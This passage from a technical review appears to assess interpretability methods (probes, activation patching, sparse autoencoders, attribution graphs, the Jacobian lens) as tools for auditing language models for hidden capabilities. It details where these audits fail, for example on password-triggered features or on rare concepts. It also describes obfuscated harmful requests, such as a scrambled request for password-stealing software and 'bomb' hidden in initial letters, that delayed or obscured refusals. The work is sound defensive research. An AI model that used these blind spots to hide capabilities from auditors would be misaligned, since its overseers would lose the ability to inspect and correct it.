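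Linear probes for the color of each disc did little better on this network than on one with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on the random network. To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output matched a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board and found an average of 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

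Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether each disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc's color is the exclusive-or of that ownership and whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot compute. The hidden-layer probes had probably computed it themselves, like the second probe in the two-bit example. Li and colleagues' edits still worked because, if the turn stays the same, changing a disc's color also changes its owner. A successful intervention therefore shows that a network uses something that varies with the property, but not that the network represents the property in the same terms as the probe.

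Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a single direction to the activations, with an average of 0.10 errors. They also found that, late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Editing the board still changed its moves. They suggest that the network has several circuits for the same task, perhaps including a shortcut for nearly full boards. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

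### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching does not need a probe. It copies activations from one run of a model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a question about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones.
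3. See whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Researchers often report a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the two original runs. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 on the Louvre prompt and −4 on the Colosseum prompt. If a patch raises the difference on the Colosseum prompt to 2, it has closed 6 points of the 8-point gap, or 75%.

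The choice of prompts determines what patching can find. If the first prompt were "Il Colosseo è dentro", the experiment would locate the parts of the model that handle language instead of the parts that handle landmarks. Patching misses anything that works the same way in both runs. An auditor who compared two requests for attack software with different targets could find where the model represents the difference between the targets and still miss the programming skill that both requests require.

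Ablation removes an activation, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts. If the behavior then fails, the activation appears to be necessary for it. Patching can also test for necessity, by copying activations from a run where the behavior is absent into one where it occurs. Copying in the other direction tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behavior.

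Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results. If a component C works only when A and B are both intact, breaking either one stops C, but when both are broken, repairing only one does not restore it. If either A or B is enough on its own, breaking one has no effect, but when both are broken, repairing one restores C. In this second case, an auditor who tests only for necessity, by breaking one at a time, would conclude that neither A nor B matters.

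Language models do contain such alternatives. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) help the small model GPT-2 answer "Mary". When researchers ablated one of these heads, backup heads that normally contribute little took over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a component that adds 10 points to the correct answer would seem to add only 3 when ablated. The backup heads are also a small example of a latent capability, because ordinary prompts do not show what they can do.

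Interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. Suppose a hidden state contains two copies of the same bit, which always agree. Setting one to zero when the bit is 1 gives later layers a combination that never occurred in training, and the model may fail because this is unfamiliar input, even if it didn't need that copy. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, treats zero ablation as outside the normal range by construction. Patching uses values the model produced itself, so it tends to disturb the model less, but a value from one prompt may not fit the context of another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether patching restores the behavior, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and these results hold on new examples.

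### Harding's conditions for representation

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses that information to perform a task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern can misrepresent the property.

Probes provide evidence for the information condition, and interventions provide evidence for the use condition. In the two-bit example, b meets only the information condition, so on Harding's account the model does not represent it for this task. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, similarly holds that part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is present and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the model's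 predictions. Backup heads are a problem for this view, because removing a working component that has a perfect backup would leave the predictions unchanged, making the component look as if it represented nothing.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates the third condition with a network that compares pairs of inputs, such as faces. An internal variable normally tracks whether two faces have the same expression. If the network treats two different expressions as the same and then answers wrongly, it is natural to say that it misrepresented them, which helps explain the mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. This disagreement matters little in practice, because an activation that meets the other two conditions can usually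 misrepresent as well.

The same paper prefers not to make representation depend on a task, but that dependence is useful to an auditor. The output in the two-bit example ignores b, but another prompt might lead later layers to use it. A latent capability might draw on information that a model carries but does not use on the prompts examined, so an auditor should not dismiss that information because one ablation had no effect.

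### Selective features with weak effects

Recent work suggests that a feature can track a concept closely but have only a modest effect on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. It used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary, and found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the correct answer and weakly active when it was wrong. Removing one of these features lowered the correct name's average lead of nearly 4 points by about 0.7. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the remaining variation may well have contained other information about the names.

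The effects also depended on wording. When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features stayed active at close to their usual strength, but removing one had less than half its earlier effect. An auditor could therefore use such a feature to detect what the model is about to say, even if removing it would not prevent the answer. Munigety also reports that the features that best distinguished correct from incorrect names tended to have the smallest effects, but the correlation of −0.56 comes from only ten features in one small, old model and could easily be due to chance.

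In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found a similar mismatch in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They increased features identified by four interpretability methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, and checked whether the text changed accordingly. For example, increasing a feature for references to Paris should produce more of them. Success varied across features and models, and strong interventions often made the text incoherent. Some failures may reflect wrong labels, since the researchers point to frequent errors in the labeling of sparse autoencoder features.

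### Values that models fail to state

A model can also carry information that it fails to give when asked directly. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, gave five open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, puzzles such as packing items into as few bins as possible. They asked the models for numerical properties of each puzzle and separately trained probes to predict the same properties from the models' activations. The models reliably reported numbers they could copy from the text but did much worse on those that needed calculation, such as averages. The probes recovered part of the information missing from the models' answers. The gap was smaller in larger models but remained even when the researchers asked some of the models to reason step by step.

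This might mean that the models had worked out the averages but could not express them. But Da Ros and colleagues warn that their probes may have relied on other properties that correlate with the right answer. If puzzles with more items also have larger averages, a probe could estimate the average from the length of the text. They also pooled the activations for a whole puzzle into a single vector, and if pooling means averaging over the tokens, it could do some of the arithmetic for the model. An intervention would help decide between these explanations. If changing the supposed average in the activations changed how the model chose to solve the puzzle, the model would be using a value that it could not state.

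## Cataloguing active features and tracing their effects

A probe can detect only a property that someone has already named. An auditor who does not know how a model represents computer attacks may prefer to start with a broad catalogue of the features in its activations. Sparse autoencoders produce such a catalogue from unlabeled activations. Attribution graphs then show how these features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers have used these methods to discover mechanisms they had not anticipated, but both methods can find only features that are active on the text the researchers choose.

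### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, an autoencoder can try to recover the directions and their strengths from a large sample of activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was then selling to the public. Their autoencoder first calculates the strength of each feature, then uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

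fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Here x is the activation vector and x̂ is the rebuilt version. Each of the F features has a direction, dᵢ, and the list of these directions is the dictionary. The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when entry i is active, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these except x to minimise the average of

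‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)‖d_F‖)

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the activation. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, which pushes the autoencoder to use few of them, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long.

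The penalty favors the description with the lowest total feature strength, which may not be the true one. In the pentagon example, cooking and French, each at strength 1, add up to the same vector as chemistry at strength 0.62. Both descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly, but the penalty is 2λ for the true description, cooking and French, and only 0.62λ for chemistry.

Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token. One entry was active on the names of functions that add numbers in computer code. It was also active on a function that did no adding itself but called one that did. When the researchers strengthened this entry while the model processed code that multiplied 1 by 2, the model output 3 and an explanation that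 the code returned a sum.

### What the training text leaves out

The training loss depends only on activations from the training text. Suppose a model has a feature for a secret password that never occurs in that text. The feature's strength is zero in every training activation, so it adds nothing for the autoencoder to reconstruct. An entry for it could not reduce the error, and any activity in that entry would add to the penalty. If the feature instead had a strength of exactly 3 on every token, the constant vector c could absorb it without adding to the penalty. An entry for a feature that never varies on the training text therefore would not lower the loss. An entry might point in the right direction by chance, but an auditor would have no examples from which to label it.

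A second model could lack the password feature but have identical activations on the training text. With the same random starting values, the autoencoder would produce the same dictionary for both models, so an auditor could not tell from the dictionaries which model had the password feature.

An unused ability can still be partly visible. A model that could write attack software would probably use features for loops and network connections, and these features also vary in ordinary code. The dictionary would then contain some of the parts, but nothing in it would indicate that the model could combine them into an attack.

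Similarly, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that dictionaries trained only on general text had very few features for refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model. The model learned to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, after its main training on general text, which presumably contains few assistants turning down requests. Researchers can add such conversations to the dictionaries' training text, but only if they already know what kind of text to add.

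### The London boroughs

A concept can also be missing from the dictionary because it is rare. To check whether the dictionary covered a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active entries on the last token. The model then described each entry from examples of text that activated it, and a person judged whether any description specifically indicated the concept.

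A search of the largest dictionary found entries for only about 60% of the London boroughs, or roughly 19 out of 32. Yet the model could list every borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them. An auditor who treated the dictionary as an inventory of the model's knowledge would have wrongly concluded that the model did not know the dozen or so missing boroughs. The search may have missed some entries, since it covered only five entries on one token at one layer.

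Templeton and colleagues checked which single-word names had dictionary entries, using 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Common names nearly always had an entry, and rare ones usually did not. A name had a 50% chance of having an entry when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. An entry counted as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The table applies this rule to the three dictionaries.

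| Total entries | Dead entries | Live entries | Frequency that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Just under once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Just under once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | Just under once in 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. An obscure hacking technique could easily be that rare.

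The boroughs may be missing because the dictionary was too small. Larger dictionaries covered more. The smallest had one entry for San Francisco, while the largest had eleven more specific ones, and the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, cites theory and experiments suggesting that the number of things a model can learn grows with the square of the width of its residual stream. If Claude 3 Sonnet's stream had about 8,200 dimensions, which is the post's guess, the square would be about 67 million, more than five times the number of live entries in the largest dictionary. This comparison is only rough, because a growth rate does not determine the actual number.

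Another explanation is that the model had no separate feature for some boroughs. It might identify Bexley through several broader features that are active together, or its weights might lead from one name to the next in a memorised list. Frequency does not rule this out, because the model itself may have given separate directions only to common concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoders on text very similar to the model's training data, so they could not tell whether the autoencoder or the model had failed to learn the rare concepts.

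A larger dictionary trained on a lot of text about London would help to decide between the two explanations. If Bexley still had no entry, the second explanation would become more likely. If an entry appeared, an auditor would need an intervention to show that the model used it, such as replacing it with the entry for Barnet and checking whether answers about streets, schools and neighbouring boroughs all changed to match. Given how coverage grew, the size of the dictionary probably explains much of the gap, but the auditor can't assume it explains all of it. For any knowledge without its own feature, the auditor may have to analyse the weights without any inputs.

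### Features of the data and features of the model

An autoencoder sees a model's activations but not what later layers do with them, so some of the patterns it finds may come from the text and play no part in the model's computation. Suppose every French recipe in the training text uses grams and every English one uses ounces. The autoencoder could reduce its sparsity penalty by representing language and units with a single feature, even if the model's later layers use them separately. An auditor might not notice that the two had been combined until the model processed a French recipe that used ounces.

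Even without such a pattern in the text, the penalty can favor the wrong features. A model might have separate directions for French, English, cooking and sport, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, with each text having one language and one topic. A dictionary with these four entries represents a French recipe with two of them, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one entry for each combination of language and topic also has four entries, but it needs only one for the recipe, for a penalty of √2λ, or about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favors the combinations because of their lower penalty, even if no later layer treats "French cooking" as a unit.

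Networks with random weights show how much readable structure can come from the text alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia family of open models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. They sampled 100 entries from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them in words. They scored each description by how well the language model could use it to judge whether the words highlighted in a text were the ones that activated the entry.

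In the larger models, entries from random networks scored about as well as entries from trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance in a control experiment that gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred. Random networks probably score well because language already consists of distinct words that each occur rarely. A random network still gives "recipe" a different activation from "football", and an autoencoder can turn that difference into an entry with an accurate label, even though the network cannot do anything useful with either word.

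The scores did not reflect every difference between trained and random networks. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while entries in random networks mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and earlier studies of one-layer language models and of networks trained on chess had also found clear differences. Heap and colleagues accept that some entries reflect learned computation, but argue that a high average score is not enough to show it.

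The addition feature passes a harder test, because it depended on what the code did rather than on any particular word, and strengthening it changed the model's answer in the expected way. An auditor needs this kind of evidence for each feature that matters, since the overall quality of a dictionary is weak evidence about any one entry.

Attempts to repeat the results on open models have had mixed success. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used publicly available autoencoders to extract features from Llama 3.1 8B and steer the model with them, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context. Features with similar themes were also hard to tell apart. Ronge and colleagues had no access to Claude 3 Sonnet, so they had to assume that its features behave much like Llama's. Their results are therefore stronger evidence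 against relying on these features for safety in general than against any particular finding about Claude.

In a joint report by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath argue that existing tools, though imperfect, can already answer many important questions. They consider autoencoders and attribution graphs useful for suggesting hypotheses, which probes and interventions can then test. This is a good reason to study features the tools have found, but it does not help with a feature missing from the dictionary, because nobody will form a hypothesis about it.

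### Building an attribution graph

A dictionary lists what is in an activation but not how the model computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). A transcoder resembles an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, using a few active features instead of thousands of neurons.

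Their version is a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer l is

ŷ(l) = D(1,l)a(1) + D(2,l)a(2) + … + D(l,l)a(l)

where a(k) lists the strengths of the features at layer k, and the matrix D(k,l) converts them into contributions to layer l. As with an autoencoder, training minimises the squared error, here summed over all layers, plus a penalty for using many features.

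The substitute is far from exact. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of a small 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of a set of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model found easy or got wrong. To study one prompt, they therefore correct the errors for that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
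2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, and add error nodes that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the original.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at the values they had in the original run. Do the same for the factors the model uses to rescale its activations.
4. Draw a node for every active feature, input token, error and likely output, and calculate the influence of each node on later ones.
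5. Remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.
6. Group the remaining features by meaning, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

Freezing makes the influences simple to calculate. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the strength of s on this prompt and w is the total weight of the paths from s to t. The influences on t add up to its input, and t is active if this exceeds a threshold. With invented numbers, suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3. If the error nodes contribute −1, "say Austin" receives 4 in total.

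Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built a graph like this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A more direct path also led from Dallas to Austin. To test the two-step route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

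Other researchers have found a very similar route in Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ADAG* (2026), which introduces a system that describes attribution graphs automatically. This makes it less likely that the route is peculiar to one model or transcoder.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

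Frozen attention patterns account for some of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step affected the answer by directing attention to option B, and the method takes attention patterns as given.

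Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). An attention score depends on the product of two activation vectors, one at the token that receives information and one at the token that may supply it. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of contributions from pairs of features. In the multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features on option B that attracted attention, and they could change the model's answer by adding these features to another option. However, because the method uses autoencoders instead of transcoders, the influences that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

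Another part of the computation goes unexplained because the dictionaries do not fully reconstruct the activations. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in its activations. In an attribution graph, the unexplained part appears as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request. The model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Transcoders do worst on text unlike their training data, which is the kind of text an auditor would use to look for hidden behavior.

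A graph also covers only one prompt. The joint report describes graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Evidence from other methods suggests that models represent numbers on a spiral and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition instead show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each covering certain combinations of inputs. The transcoder may match the model's answers while breaking up the structure that produces them. An auditor therefore can't tell from a graph of one success how far the ability extends.

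### When the reason is a feature that is off

An attribution graph normally includes only active features. If a feature's strength a_s is zero, a_s × w is also zero, however large the weight w is. But a feature may be off because another feature suppressed it, and the model might have behaved differently if it had been on.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport a person plays. The model generated "Basketball" for Michael Jordan and a statement that it could not find a record of Michael Batkin, an unknown name. A group of "can't answer" features appears to be on by default whenever the model acts as an assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while features for known people and known answers suppress them. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

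| Influence on "can't answer" | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| The model is acting as an assistant | +5 | +5 |
| The name is unfamiliar | +2 | 0 |
| The answer is known | 0 | −8 |
| Total | +7 | −3 |
| Result | On | Off |

With these numbers, a standard graph for the Jordan question would show how the model arrived at basketball but would leave out the "can't answer" feature because it is off, even though its being off is part of why the model answered at all. In the real model, some of these features were only weaker for Jordan, not completely off.

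Interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

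Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words in a prompt and asked a model how to make one. The model spelled out the word and began to comply before refusing. The graph for the start of its answer showed mostly copying and grammar, and did not explain why the refusal came so late. To find the reason, the researchers had to compare this prompt with a direct request, which the model refused at once. Two features related to harmful requests were active on the word "BOMB", but at only about 30% and 10% of their strength in the direct request. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on that word switched on the "harmful request" features. This suggests that the model had recognised the word but had not yet connected it with the instruction to make one.

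Tens of millions of features may be off on any prompt, and few of them matter. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for features that are on for one of two similar prompts and off for the other, such as a prompt about Michael Batkin and one about Michael Jordan. They also suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on. Suppression within attention is no easier to find, since Kamath and colleagues still look for the important cases by hand. Comparing prompts works only if the auditor has a prompt that switches the feature on, and the auditor may not yet have one for a latent capability.

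## Reading what a model is ready to say

An attribution graph shows the effects that active features have on one prompt, but the same activation might have different effects on other prompts. While a model reads a passage about the Louvre, its activations may contain something that would lead it to write "France" if a user asked which country the museum is in. The Jacobian lens lists such words, even if the model never writes them. Other methods train a second language model to describe activations in whole sentences. These descriptions are easier to read but harder to trust, because the second model may draw on its own knowledge rather than on the activations.

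### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens and tested it mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They build and use it in four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and pick a layer, l, and a token position, t.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the activation there would change the final layer's activation, both at t and at every later position. This table of rates of change is a Jacobian.
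3. Average the tables over all positions in the prompt, and then over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data.
4. To read an activation from layer l, multiply it by the averaged table and apply the model's usual last step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score.

In symbols,

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts and over positions t′ ≥ t

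lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(l)h))

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's own rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Averaging in step 3 turns a measure of actual effect into a measure of disposition. The table below uses invented numbers to show how strengthening one direction might change three words' scores in four settings.

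| Setting | "France" | "Paris" | "euro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question about the capital | +2 | +6 | 0 |
| A question about the currency | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| A question about which country it is | +8 | 0 | 0 |
| A recipe that never mentions the country | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +3 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

A Jacobian from the first setting alone would put "Paris" at the top, because it mixes what the direction stands for with what the model is doing with it. The average puts "France" at the top, even when the model is copying out the recipe and the direction has no effect on the output. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call this averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

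Averaging can also hide an effect. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all settings and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero. A direction that affects the output only when the prompt contains a secret password would have almost no average effect on a thousand ordinary prompts, so the lens would probably miss it even while it was active.

An experiment with the word "lightning" shows that a direction can dispose a model to say a word without making it say the word immediately. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to report anything it detected. They then added the lens's direction for "lightning" to the activations on the user's message. The model named lightning when its answer reached the point of identifying the thought, but not before. Across trials with many different words,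 the model reported the added word a little over half the time.

Two older methods also turn activations into lists of words. The logit lens applies the model's last step directly to a middle layer, as if every layer used the same directions for the same words. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer to predict the model's final output. On a prompt where the model had to identify Mars to reach the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from the early-middle layers onward, while the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at recovering intermediate steps like Mars, even when built from only ten prompts.

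### One direction with many uses

For each layer, the lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues used these directions to exchange one concept for another. For a source word s and a target word t, they put the two directions side by side in a matrix V, and then compute

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the amounts of the two directions in the activation, and σ swaps those amounts. If an activation contains 5 units of "France" and none of "China", the edited activation contains none of "France" and 5 units of "China". The part of the activation at right angles to both directions stays the same.

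Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that this swap changed the model's answers to four questions about France. The model gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese, the continent as Asia and the currency as the yuan. Separate copies of the country for each kind of question could not explain this result, because the edit would then have changed at most one answer.

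Results were more mixed in the larger test, where Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each category. The model's top answer matched the new word in 76 cases (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures occurred where the original word was only weakly present in the lens. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or represent them in different directions from those the lens assigns to the words.

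The lens also revealed reasoning steps that the model never wrote down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and in the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the hidden step worked only in layers earlier than those where swapping the answer worked. This suggests that the model identified the animal first, and that the swap didn't work merely because the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8".

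To compare these directions with the rest of the activation, Gurnee and colleagues built a second representation of each hidden step by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same thing in different words. They then split this average into two parts. The first was a combination of up to 25 word directions and accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the second part, which held most of the variance, changed the answer as expected on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers also held the word directions at their original strengths. Most of the information about the hidden step was therefore in a form that had little influence on the answer unless later layers turned it into word directions.

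Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research on language models at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### How many concepts fit

The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so some combination of word directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions in each combination, all with positive strengths. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that these combinations can produce. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active above chance, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in activations.

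Several of the 25 directions can reflect one idea. After the model had read only the word "shark", the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". To estimate how many unrelated things the J-space can hold, the researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them were among the lens's top 25 tokens in any middle layer. For unrelated words, the number stayed at about six however long the list became, and any one layer held only one or two. When the words belonged to a single category, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read only the first few, so it was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the list.

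Dehaene and Naccache had compared the figure of 25 with human working memory, which most estimates put at three or four items, and suspected that redundant words inflated the figure. The list experiment, which Gurnee and colleagues added later, supports their suspicion. It also shows that the contents change quickly, since a single color displaced most of the animals when a list moved from animals to colors.

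A concept may therefore be missing from the lens only because something else has taken its place. The model may still have access to it, because attention can retrieve activations from earlier positions. An auditor who reads the lens only at the end of a long prompt could miss a concept that was prominent a few sentences earlier.

The lens may also give no sign of an interpretation that the model represented and then dropped. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was close to the activation for one country or the other, even when the blend was nearly equal.

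### Tasks that bypass the J-space

Most of what a language model does doesn't seem to depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage followed by various tasks, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations on the question.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
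| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it includes a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, answers to questions about the language nearly always changed to match the swap, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. But the language's name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task. The lens uses rates of change from the model's own computation, but they are measured on other prompts. So a lens reading on a given prompt needs to be checked by intervention, just as a probe's reading does.

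The experiment has a weakness. The swap left the passage unchanged, so the model could still draw on its Spanish words when continuing the text. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model read a passage with lines of roughly equal length and had to continue it, which requires tracking how many characters fit on a line. It broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers anywhere. Changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties, at all positions, made no difference to the line breaks.

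When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the lens showed numbers at even more positions, though the model never had to write one, and the answer changed from F to S. Dehaene and Naccache see this as the same information moving from automatic use to deliberate access when a task requires it. The model used the count in every case, but whether the lens could detect it depended on the question. So when a concept is absent from the lens, an auditor cannot conclude that the model lacks the information, or even that the model is not using it at that moment.

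To find out what the model can do without the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across a range of layers. They spared any word that was among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that they would not simply delete the answer. Accuracy on questions with a hidden step, like the one about the spider, fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero at the heaviest setting. Fourteen broader tests gave mixed results:

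- Hardly affected: multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
- Reduced to well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5: decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, hidden-step questions, translating and writing sonnets.

Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. The written steps presumably recorded some of what the J-space would otherwise have held. A model that can reason in writing may therefore keep an ability that it would lose if it had to answer directly.

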